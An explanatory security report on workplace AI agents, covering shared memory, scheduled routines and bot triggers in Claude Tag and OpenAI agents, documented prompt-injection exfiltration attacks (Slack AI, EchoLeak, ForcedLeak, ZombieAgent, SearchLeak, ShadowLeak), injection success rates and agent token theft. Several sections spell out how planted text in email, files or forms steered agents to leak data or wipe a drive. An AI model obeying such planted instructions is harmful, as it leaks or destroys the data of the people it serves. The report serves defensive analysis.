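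These measures would probably have stopped several of the attacks in *Agents of Chaos*, especially those by strangers and impostors, but they would do less against a colleague. OpenClaw still assumes that everyone who shares a *gateway*, the program that runs the agents and connects them to chat, trusts everyone else. It describes roles as guardrails for collaboration, not protection between adversaries. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of other users' sessions on the same gateway.

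The example company could therefore put the director, the analyst and the engineer on one gateway if it is willing to let each of them use everything the agent can do. The contractor is harder to place because guests in the *Team setup* sample configuration can read every shared session, including what the tools returned, even though they must work in a sandbox and can't write in other people's sessions. For people who don't trust one another, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways with separate credentials, which means giving up the shared agent.

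## What keeps acting after the conversation ends?

If the example company removes the contractor from the channel, the contractor can't give the agent any more instructions there. But the agent may have saved an earlier instruction as a note, or turned it into a job that runs every morning. Other software that posts in the channel may also be able to start the agent when nobody is there.

| What remains | What a person does first | What sets off the action later |
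|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Tells the agent something that it writes down | A request from someone who may not know about the note |
| A routine | Asks for a recurring job | The clock, or an event such as a code change |
| A trigger | Sets up the agent or a bot to react to messages | A message or event, which may come from outside the company |

With these three mechanisms, the people who see the result may never have seen the instruction that caused it, whereas in MURMUR's live attacks the hostile message was in the same transcript as the request it affected.

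### How a note reaches a later session

A language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations while people are using it. Anything an agent carries into a later session comes from saved text, which it may read weeks afterward and on behalf of a different person.

In Claude Tag, a channel member can ask Claude to remember something, and Claude also saves facts on its own, such as decisions made in the channel. These notes belong to the channel, not to individual people, and anyone in the channel can read, add or correct them by talking to Claude. Claude can also open transcripts of the channel's earlier sessions.

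Suppose the engineer asks Claude to remember that test servers belong in the research budget. Months later, after the company has changed that policy, the analyst asks for a cost comparison. Claude may still sort the costs under the old policy, and the analyst may not know why. Anthropic warns that old notes can describe owners or conventions that no longer exist, and suggests reviewing them weekly. *No Attacker Needed* recorded the same kind of unintentional mistake.

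### A fact that crossed channels

Pluto Security, a company that sells security software for workplace AI, tested Claude Tag in July 2026 in a Slack workspace it controlled. One user had Claude save a harmless invented fact in a public channel. Another user, who had never joined that channel, asked about it in a different public channel. Claude repeated the fact word for word and linked to the original message.

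Anthropic had designed the product to work this way. According to the July version of its *What Claude Tag remembers*, Claude automatically shared memory from public channels across the workspace. The loss of secrecy was limited, because Slack members can usually search public channels themselves. But when Claude saved the fact, it said the note would be available for future threads "in this channel", so the user could reasonably have expected it to stay there.

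Claude also brought up the fact later when answering an open-ended question that didn't mention it, and added that other people had recently asked about it. A colleague could therefore learn what others had been asking. In its guide to securing Claude Tag, Pluto Security warns that a plausible false statement could spread the same way and that later users could take it as authoritative. The link to the original message would help only if someone opened it.

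When the testers saved the same fact from a private channel, it didn't appear in public ones. Fortune (2026) had reported at launch that a Claude used by the human resources team would not pass information to engineering. Pluto's results support that only for private channels.

Because the team shares Claude's memory, Claude refused to save a value that a tester described as an access code. It saved the value when the tester described it as harmless. The refusal therefore depended partly on the user describing the secret honestly.

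### What Anthropic changed

By October, Anthropic had divided the shared memory into two kinds of notes. Channel notes now stay in their channel, whether public or private. Claude reads workspace notes in every channel and can add to them from any public channel. The fact in Pluto's test would now reach the second channel only if Claude saved it as a workspace note.

In July, Claude would stop reading a private channel's notes if the channel became public. That protection is now gone, so Claude keeps reading the notes, and anyone in the channel can ask what they contain. A company should therefore check the notes before it makes a private channel public.

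Private channels can read workspace notes but can't add to them. This keeps secrets in, but it doesn't keep false information out. For a note to move safely from channel *a* to channel *b*, two conditions have to hold:

secrecy: readers of *b* ⊆ people allowed to read *a*

accuracy: people who can write notes in *a* ⊆ people whom *b* trusts to write notes

The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in the first group is also in the second. Suppose the company has 500 employees and a private finance channel with four members. A workspace note meets the secrecy condition in that channel, because the four members are among the 500 people who may read it. It probably fails the accuracy condition, because any employee who can use Claude in a public channel could try to save a workspace note. A false note about how finance approves invoices could then influence the agent in the finance channel, even though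 the note's author has never been able to join that channel.

Under the "Channel only" setting, Claude cannot read or save workspace notes while a guest is present. Guests can still have Claude change the channel's own notes, as can people from another company in a channel the two companies share. If a contractor joins as a guest, has Claude change a note and then leaves, the new wording stays until someone corrects it.

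### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide memory

OpenAI described its division in April 2026, for workspace agents. It may not apply to the newer @ChatGPT.

| Memory from | OpenAI workspace agents, April 2026 | Claude Tag, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A private conversation | Separate for each user in ChatGPT | Separate for each direct-message conversation |
| A Slack channel | Separate for each channel where the company has deployed the agent | Separate channel notes |
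| The whole workspace | No shared level in OpenAI's description | Workspace notes, which Claude reads in every channel |

OpenAI doesn't let an agent combine its ChatGPT memory with its Slack memory, so a bad note from the analyst's private session shouldn't affect the team's channel. A bad note in one Slack channel shouldn't affect another either. But a team with ten channels may have to teach the agent the same convention ten times. Claude Tag needs only one workspace note, but a mistake in that note can affect all ten channels.

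In both products, two people in the same channel, such as the contractor and the analyst, share its memory, so it matters who may change a note and whether anyone can tell who did. OpenAI logs each time an agent reads, writes or deletes memory, which could help a company trace a bad note after it has caused damage.

### ZombieAgent

An outsider can also plant a note without talking to the agent. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, the security researcher Zvika Babo hid instructions in a file. When a user shared the file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved two rules in its memory for that user. One rule was to open a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

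From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering the user, even in new chats. In the demonstration, the task was to leak private data. The user had to share the file only once. Because the first rule pointed to an email, the attacker could presumably change the task later by sending a new email.

OpenAI had already restricted how memory and connected apps could be used together, but left a gap. Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability 81 days later, on 16 December. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, an attack that led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without needing to send any data out.

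ZombieAgent affected one person's memory, but in a channel the same kind of rule could run on everyone's requests. Pluto's testers tried to make Claude Tag follow planted text meant to have a lasting effect, and Claude refused every time. But they used a small set of attacks, and Claude Tag ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, so a better attack might still work and other models might respond differently.

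### One sentence creates a daily job

A routine starts with an ordinary message, such as a request for a summary of open threads every weekday at nine. Claude saves the task and its schedule. At nine, the software restarts the agent, which carries out the task using the channel's connections. In July, according to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, Claude could also watch other channels or follow a *pull request*, a proposed change to code.

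In Pluto Security's test, one channel member asked for a daily status post. Claude created the job immediately, without asking for confirmation or a second person's approval, and told the channel that any member could change or pause it. Pluto found no setting that would require approval. Anthropic still lets channel members create routines.

As Anthropic points out, a routine can't reach anything the channel can't, so the contractor gains no new access by creating one. But the routine extends the contractor's influence to times when they are away. Claude also checks its connections again on each request, so an old routine could probably use a connection that an administrator added to the channel later.

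The person responsible for a scheduled routine can be hard to identify. The director might create a report, the contractor edit it, and the agent then run it at night under its own account. Pluto's testers found that the administrator's list of scheduled work showed each routine's schedule and instructions but not its creator, so an administrator had to find the creator by tracing the routine back to the Slack thread where it began.

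Under the July rules, routines kept running after their creator left the company but stopped if someone removed the creator from the channel. This is useful when a departing analyst has set up the month-end report, but it also means closing someone's company account may not stop their routines. Pluto Security recommends removing departing employees from Claude Tag channels as a separate step.

Pluto's testers put an instruction to create a daily routine inside a support ticket and asked Claude to summarise the ticket. Claude summarised the reported bug, pointed out that the instruction hadn't come from the user, and did not create the routine. This is encouraging, but the refusal came from the model's judgement, and anyone allowed to use Claude in the channel could have created the same routine by asking.

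A legitimate routine also gives attackers repeated chances. Suppose a job reads the shared mailbox every weekday, and each run has a 0.1% chance of meeting a planted instruction and obeying it. Over 260 runs in a year, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁶⁰ ≈ 23%

The runs aren't fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. But if an attack succeeds, there may be nobody waiting for the answer who could notice a problem.

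By default, OpenAI requires a person to approve each change an agent makes in a connected app before it happens, although this can delay overnight jobs and builders can change the setting. OpenAI also logs when someone creates, changes or deletes a trigger.

### Messages that start work without a request

Under the default setting, "Respond automatically", Claude Tag reads the messages in a channel, including those that don't mention it, and decides what to do with each one. Anthropic says it usually does nothing. It may offer help or post a short answer, but it starts a larger task for an untagged message only if someone in the channel has told it to take on that kind of work.

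Claude saves that permission in the channel's memory and applies it to everyone's messages. If the contractor had asked Claude to investigate every billing question, the analyst's passing question about a high bill could later start an investigation that neither of them had specifically requested.

A message can also affect work in another thread. If the contractor writes in the main channel that the test servers have moved to a different budget, Claude may pass this on to the session preparing the analyst's comparison. Claude doesn't mention this in the main channel, though it reports any resulting changes in the analyst's thread. Running threads in separate sessions therefore protects less against a colleague's false information than it might seem to.

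Claude stops this automatic reading about 100 messages after its last post, or after more than 10 days without a mention or a post of its own, unless the channel is attached to on-call work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, any member can switch automatic replies off. An administrator can lock the setting.

Scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start without anyone prompting them in a chat. They can start on a schedule, after an event on the code host GitHub, or when another program sends a web request with the right token. If each new pull request starts a task and outsiders can open pull requests, they may be able to choose when the agent runs and supply some of the text it reads.

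### Can a bot start Claude Tag?

Security researchers disagreed about this in July. Slack normally stores a mention as a reference to the account, not just as the characters in its name. Tego AI (2026), a start-up that sells controls for AI agents, announced on 14 July that the plain text "@Claude" had been enough to start Claude Tag, even in messages from bots. In its demonstration, Claude used the organisation's own connection to follow a bot's instructions to retrieve internal information, post it in Slack and delete the original.

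According to Tego AI, Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and disputed that plain text or bot messages could start a session under the default configuration. Pluto Security independently found that Claude Tag ignored messages that programs posted through Slack's API and responded only to messages people typed.

Anthropic's documentation from that month, *Control when Claude Tag responds*, didn't mention bots, so it doesn't settle the matter. By December, Anthropic had published an explicit rule that Claude replies to messages from bots, automated alerts and Slack workflows that include @Claude. The exceptions are channels where automatic replies are off and channels shared with another company.

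A bot can therefore start Claude today under the default settings, as Tego AI warned, but that doesn't prove Tego AI was right about the defaults in July. Both tests may have been accurate, since Claude Tag was in beta and the two workspaces may have had different versions, settings or saved instructions. The current rule also doesn't confirm that a bot could make Claude delete a file, because Claude would have to comply with the request and the connection would have to permit deletion.

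If bots can start the agent, a monitoring program could have Claude investigate an outage while the engineers are asleep. But bots often copy text from outside the company, such as a customer's message from a support form. If that text contained "@Claude" and Claude accepted it as a mention, a stranger could start the agent without a Slack account.

Anthropic applies restrictions on who may use Claude only to messages that people send directly, so Claude can still reply to a bot. If the example company bars the contractor from using Claude, it also needs to check which bots and workflows the contractor can use to post in the channel.

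### Removing what remains

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily delete what it has saved. If someone removes Claude from a channel, its notes and routines remain and return if someone adds it back. If an administrator deletes a bundle of credentials, Claude loses the access they provided but keeps its notes and routines. Anthropic says archiving a Slack channel doesn't delete any of Claude's data either.

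An administrator can delete the notes, routines and session transcripts together by removing the channel's scope, Anthropic's term for its configuration in Claude Tag. That would also erase everything useful the team has taught the agent. If only the contractor is leaving, the company can instead ask Claude to list its notes and routines, and then correct or stop the ones it no longer wants.

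## How does an attack pass from one connected service to another?

A planted instruction can enter through one service, make an agent collect data from a second and send it out through a third. Security researchers have demonstrated this on products that many companies use. The table shows the routes of five such attacks.

| Attack | Where the hostile text entered | Where the data was | How the data left | What the victim did |
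|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | A public channel | A private channel | A link in the answer | Asked a question and clicked the link |
| Anthropic's Slack server, 2025 | A document or code file | Another channel or a local file | A link preview | Had the agent read the file and let it post |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | An email | Mail, files and chats | An image request relayed by Microsoft Teams | Asked Copilot a work question |
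| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | A form on a website | Customer records | An image request to an approved domain | Asked the agent about the form entry |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | A link | Mail, calendar and files | A request relayed by a Microsoft service | Clicked the link |

Nobody appears to have reported a real theft by any of these five routes.

### Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on a developer who had saved an API key (a secret code that lets software use a service) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but couldn't open that channel, so they created a public channel, which nobody else joined, and left an instruction there.

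When the developer later asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages, and Slack AI followed the attacker's instruction. It showed the developer what looked like an error message, with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server.

The developer had never seen the public channel and was unlikely to find it afterwards, because Slack AI cited only the developer's private channel as its source and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results.

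PromptArmor reported the attack on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack called the evidence insufficient and said that letting members search public channels was "intended behavior". That accurately described the search, but in this attack a public message had controlled an answer that contained a private message. PromptArmor's timeline ends with Slack's reply and records no fix.

This attacker needed a Slack account, but on the day of the report Slack AI also began to use uploaded files and documents from Google Drive. PromptArmor hadn't tested this but thought it highly likely that someone outside the company could now carry out the attack by planting an instruction in a PDF and waiting for an employee to upload it.

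### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs stole data from Copilot with one email. The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything.

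For each question, Copilot retrieves only the passages in the mailbox that best match it, so a hostile email has no effect until an employee asks about something the email seems to cover. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave. The email also got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.

When Copilot retrieved the email, the instruction made it choose the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into the address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, sending the full address to the server that holds the image.

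Microsoft had anticipated this kind of leak and let the Copilot page load images only from approved addresses, most of them its own. But one approved address belonged to a Teams service that fetches outside web pages for users. The browser contacted Teams, which the rule permitted, and Teams contacted the attacker's server and passed on the secret.

The attacker could take only what was in the context window at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had retrieved. But the email stayed in the mailbox, so a later question could lead Copilot to retrieve it again. Aim Labs also got Copilot to leave the email out of its list of sources.

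Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Ravia believes no setting available to them could have prevented the attack. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

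### ForcedLeak

Many companies that use Salesforce have a form on their website where potential customers can leave an enquiry. Salesforce saves each entry as a "lead" in the company's customer records. Its Agentforce agents can read those records, so a stranger can fill in the form with text that an agent may later read.

Noma Security planted an instruction this way. It had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the new lead, as Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains. Agentforce then carried out both the employee's request and the hidden one. According to The Hacker News (2025), Agentforce looked up sensitive lead information and sent it in an image request to a domain Noma controlled.

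Salesforce, like Microsoft, had a list of domains from which the page could load images. Willison (2025) points out that one domain stayed on the list after its registration had expired. Noma registered it. The browser could then contact Noma's server, because the rule checked only the domain's name, not its owner.

Salesforce took back control of the domain and stopped Agentforce from sending output to addresses that aren't on a trusted list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. The fix should stop an agent from contacting an arbitrary server, but it relies on another list, and somebody has to remove domains from it when they expire.

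### A leak through a link preview

When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers usually visit the page to show a preview. *Security Advisory*, from the security research blog Embrace The Red, shows how an agent can leak data this way when it uses an MCP server that lets it read and post Slack messages. Anthropic had published the server as an example, and it is separate from Claude Tag.

In one test, a user asked Claude to summarise a document and post the summary to a team channel. An instruction in the document made Claude read the latest message in a different channel and add a link whose address contained that message. When Slack visited the link to make a preview, it sent the message to the tester's web server. In another test, an instruction written in invisible characters in a code file made Claude Code leak a key from a file on the developer's computer.

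The user only had to let Claude post the message, either by approving it or by having turned off approvals earlier, and nobody had to click the link. An administrator who limited this server to a single private channel could reasonably conclude that nothing posted there would leave the company. If previews work this way in the example channel, the thread becomes a fourth exit, and the number of possible routes rises from 36 to 48.

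Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, although the advisory says it is unclear whether the report was the reason. Anthropic doesn't plan to fix the flaw. People were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week when the advisory appeared. Users can prevent the leak by adding two settings that turn off previews. The advisory describes only its author's tests.

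### Why every step was allowed

In the Slack preview test, Claude had permission to read the document, read the other channel and post in the team's channel. Slack had permission to visit a link to preview it. An administrator checking these four permissions one at a time would probably have approved them all.

Each permission covers one action by one account, but the leak depended on how the actions were connected. Text from the document directed a message from one channel into a link in another. No program tracked where the instruction came from or where the data was going, so none could block the combination.

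Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. In EchoLeak, the attacker had no access to the employee's files but used an email to exploit Copilot's access, which made Copilot a confused deputy.

Not every service worked properly. Microsoft's filter missed the hostile email, Salesforce had approved a domain that anyone could buy, and Slack AI failed to cite a message it had used. The Slack preview came closest to working as intended, because its designers meant it to visit links. In the other cases, an ordinary defect completed a dangerous combination. Repairing the defect closes one way to get data out, but the agent still reads strangers' text alongside private data, and an attacker can look for another way.

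The same combination occurs in ChatGPT's connections. In ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from ChatGPT's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's security software might have no record of it. The researchers who demonstrated ShadowLeak reported success in every repeated test. AgentFlayer, another 2025 demonstration, started with a shared document and took data from a connected Google Drive.

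### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, researchers again found a way to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through one of Microsoft's own services. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search that an attacker could combine.

The first flaw was in how Copilot handled web addresses. A link to a search page can contain the search terms, so the page opens with the results. Copilot also accepted terms from a link, but it could treat them as instructions. An attacker could put a request in a link and send the link to an employee. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot ran the request with the employee's access to mail, meetings and files.

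The second flaw was a *race condition*, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Web pages normally neutralise any code in text they display, but this flaw allowed code in Copilot's answer to take effect. The third flaw let the attacker make a Microsoft server send a request. According to ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*, the page's list of approved addresses didn't stop the leak because the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's own systems. The employee saw only that Copilot was thinking.

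The Next Web points out that the link led to a real microsoft.com address, so software that screens links for fraud was unlikely to flag it. An employee who checked the domain before clicking would have found nothing wrong.

What an attacker could do with one click depended on what the employee had stored. Varonis lists email, meeting details, company files and the one-time codes that some services send by email to confirm a login. An attacker who already had the password for one of those services might be able to use the code to log in, even if Copilot couldn't open that service.

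Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published it, and ThreatCluster reports no known use by criminals. SearchLeak was somewhat harder to use than EchoLeak because it required a click, not just an ordinary question. In the last step of both attacks, a Microsoft service that the page trusted would contact an outside server when given its address. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams in 2025, and Varonis found a different one.

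VentureBeat mentions another case from 2026, in which PromptArmor got data out of Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, through an Anthropic address that the product allowed. A vendor's own domain is useful to attackers for sending data out because the product usually has to trust it. A list of approved domains therefore protects much less if any service on it will forward data or accept uploads for other customers.

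An attack can also cross services without sending any data out. Straiker's *The Enterprise's Quiet Failure Mode* describes a test in which one harmless-looking email caused Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to wipe a Google Drive. Because the harm was deletion, a backup would have been more useful than any restriction on outgoing traffic.

### Which connections do attackers use?

Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, also counted the connections involved in its successful test attacks. Email was involved in 68.8% of them, shared drives in 56.2%, documents and spreadsheets in 14.1%, GitHub in 7.8%, calendars in 4.7% and team chat in 3.1%. The percentages add up to about 155% because one attack can use several connections.

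The ranking is plausible, since strangers can write to a mailbox and companies keep valuable files on drives. But the percentages are shares of the attacks that worked, and Straiker doesn't say how many attacks it tried through each connection. If its testers mostly sent emails, email would lead the table even if chat were just as easy to attack. The test set may also be small, since all six percentages match whole numbers of attacks out of 64, from 44 for email down to 2 for team chat.

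Straiker's figure that 91% of successful attacks ended in silent data theft has the same limitation, because testers who set out to steal data will mostly record thefts. A company can use the table to decide which connections to examine first, but it can't conclude that team chat is safe or that 91% of real attacks would go unnoticed.

### How often do the newest models obey?

The attacks above worked on models from 2024 to mid-2026, and some models have since become much harder to hijack. The best detailed figures come from Gray Swan, a company that organises competitions in attacking AI models. It built a test from 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models, in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and using graphical interfaces. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

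Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A company that lets an agent use several models therefore can't assume the best one's rate applies to all of them.

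Attackers' success against Fable 5.1 also depended on the kind of work it was doing. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code, and none when it used tools. Tool use is the closest of the three to how an agent works with a connected mailbox or drive.

The published rates, including that zero, probably understate what a serious attacker could achieve. Gray Swan collected the attacks in competitions against other models, and Anthropic reports only models that weren't targets. This keeps the comparison fair, because models that were targets typically do worse. But a serious attacker would adapt the attack to the model the victim uses.

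The comparison between companies is also imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while Anthropic understands that the other companies' public services may have included some. But safety filters also sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This doesn't seem to have affected the result much, since the older model failed once in 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 failed four times in 5,471.

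Changing the test can affect the measured attack success rate as much as changing the model. In July, Schneier quoted a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, its rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had made nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks available for the comparison.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures for attacks that hide instructions in material from tools. These succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against the related model Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which made Sol slightly the weakest of the three. On the Gray Swan test in July, Sol was clearly the strongest. Attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two sets of results rank the models in opposite orders, so which model looks safest to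 a buyer depends on which test they trust.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four AI companies and found that they report different things, which makes quick comparisons unreliable. Results from one vendor's own products are even harder to generalise. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, but the tests used Anthropic's own software.

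Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, in separate tests run without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. That matters in a shared channel, where the attacker may be a participant who can send the agent such requests directly.

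### Why a rate of 0.1% can still matter

An attacker doesn't have to choose one victim. As Anthropic points out, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a chance *p* of obeying, the expected number of hijacked agents among *N* recipients is:

expected successes = *N* × *p*

An attacker who emails 1,000 recipients with a success rate of 0.1% would succeed once on average. Many of the agents may run on the same model and receive the same words, so most such emails would probably fail everywhere, and a rare one would work against many companies at once.

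Attackers can also practise, since anyone can open an account with the same model, connect it to an invented mailbox and test one version of an email after another. They then send only the version that worked, so the company under attack might see a single message even though the attacker made hundreds of attempts. The attacker doesn't know the real agent's instructions or tools, so some attacks that work in testing would still fail.

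Software can do much of this searching. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find successful attacks and tested it against GPT-5.1, an older model, in an internal copy of the competition scenarios used by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses before criminals do, but a criminal with a similar tool could make far more attempts than by hand.

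Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In older results reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. Fable 5.1 is far more resistant, but its published rates stop at 15 attempts, so they don't show how it would hold up against 200.

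The rates also leave out steps that make theft harder. For an attack by email to succeed, the agent has to read the message, obey it, find something valuable and have a way to send it out. If half of the hostile emails never came up in a search, for example, and half of the remaining attempts had no way to send data out, an obedience rate of 0.1% would become a theft rate of 0.025%. Four campaigns of a thousand emails each would then produce one theft on average. An attacker can send another thousand emails for very little money, and a company can't undo the theft of its customer records.

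## What happens when an agent's credentials are stolen or forged?

EchoLeak and similar attacks succeed only if a model follows instructions in a stranger's text. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need the model at all, because most services accept a token from whoever presents it. Someone who copied the token for the example company's data warehouse could send queries from another computer, and the warehouse would probably log them as the agent's.

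The limits attached to the token still apply, so the thief could read the warehouse but not alter it. The agent isn't involved, so its approval prompts and its training against planted text don't help.

A thief with a token also needs only a store, not a source or an exit, because the service sends the data straight to the thief. An agent connected only to ten internal databases could therefore lose the data in all ten if someone stole its tokens and could reach the databases over the network.

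### Why changing a password may not help

A service checks a person's password at login and then issues another credential for later requests. Changing the password doesn't necessarily cancel credentials the service has already issued. Two-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, has the same weakness because it also protects only the login.

| Credential | What it does | How long it usually works | Effect of a new password |
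|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Opens a service within stated permissions | Often minutes to an hour | Often none before it expires |
| Refresh token | Obtains new access tokens | Often weeks or longer | Depends on the service |
| Session cookie | Keeps a browser logged in | Often days or weeks | Depends on the service |
| Application secret | Proves that a request comes from a particular program | Until it expires or someone replaces it | None |

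Refresh tokens matter most for agents that work unattended. A routine that runs every night can't depend on its owner to log in each time, so the software keeps a refresh token and exchanges it for a new access token when necessary. A thief who has the refresh token, and any application secret the service also requires, can get new access tokens the same way.

Microsoft's login system, Entra, can end a session early in services that support the feature. The vendor Everywan, citing Microsoft's documentation, lists five events that trigger this, including a password change. Finding malware on the user's computer is not on the list, but it may indirectly end the session if it leads Microsoft's software to rate the user as high-risk.

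A company that suspects a theft therefore has to revoke the credential itself. To do that, it has to know that the credential exists and which service issued it.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connected Drift to their other systems, often including Salesforce, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

According to Salesloft's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft didn't explain how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

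From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to access customers' Salesforce systems. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. *The Trust Cascade* (2026), an analysis by the threat-intelligence company CYFIRMA, presents it as confirmed that the attackers logged in to more than 700. Google's wording is safer because a Drift customer could be exposed without losing any Salesforce records. Elastic, for example, found that its Salesforce system was unaffected but that one email account had been exposed through a separate connection, Drift Email.

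Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. On 28 August, Google widened its warning in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), advising customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. This suggests that the first revocations hadn't covered every connection. Salesforce also disabled its connection to Salesloft and, according to SecurityWeek, restored it on 7 September.

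Twelve days was much longer than the attackers needed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found that the attackers copied a database from its system in about three minutes on 17 August. They then tried to delete the record of the job, but other logs survived. An access token that expired after an hour would have left time for 20 such downloads. Short token lifetimes limit how long a thief can keep coming back, but they don't prevent a quick theft.

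Revoking Drift's tokens also didn't protect the information the attackers had already obtained. They searched the Salesforce records for passwords and keys, which people sometimes paste into support requests. Each one they found would keep working until its owner replaced it. CYFIRMA reports that extortionists later threatened a company with data that reportedly came partly from the Drift thefts.

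The activity looked to each customer like Drift's usual use of Salesforce. CYFIRMA concludes that only someone comparing many customers could have noticed the anomaly. That seems too strong, because a customer could reasonably set an alarm for a chat agent that downloads a whole database in three minutes.

### Vercel and Context.ai

The 2026 breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, began at Context.ai, an AI tool supplier. According to CYFIRMA, malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February and copied the employee's Google Workspace credentials.

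A Vercel employee had connected a company Google account to Context.ai and granted it broad access. The attacker used that access to enter a Vercel environment and list its environment variables, settings that often hold passwords and keys. Vercel gave extra encryption to variables that someone had marked as sensitive, so the attacker could see only the unmarked ones.

Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, between 50 and 77 days after the infection. It may have revoked the attacker's access sooner, since a company can do that before announcing a breach. The security company Trend Micro first suggested a wider exposure, then corrected itself to say that the confirmed damage was limited to teams whose access the attacker had directly compromised. Someone on a criminal forum offered what they described as Vercel's data for $2 million, but nobody has independently verified the offer.

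One employee's approval had made Vercel's security depend on the security of Context.ai's staff computers, so the attack didn't require infecting Vercel's own computers. Vercel could have reviewed every connection its own agents had and still missed this one, because it belonged to a tool that an employee had added.

### The theft of Claude sessions

Lumma Stealer was also among the malware used in a series of thefts from Claude users, which Anthropic disclosed in late August 2026. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, quotes the company's notice to victims. The malware typically arrived with an unofficial download or a malicious app and copied saved passwords and browser cookies. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

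A thief with a copied session cookie appears to Claude as a user who has already logged in. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. According to the part of the notice quoted by Search Engine Journal, signing out cancels the session everywhere, including the thief's copy. But signing out doesn't remove the malware, which can copy the next cookie when the victim logs in again, so Anthropic told victims to clean their computers before changing any passwords.

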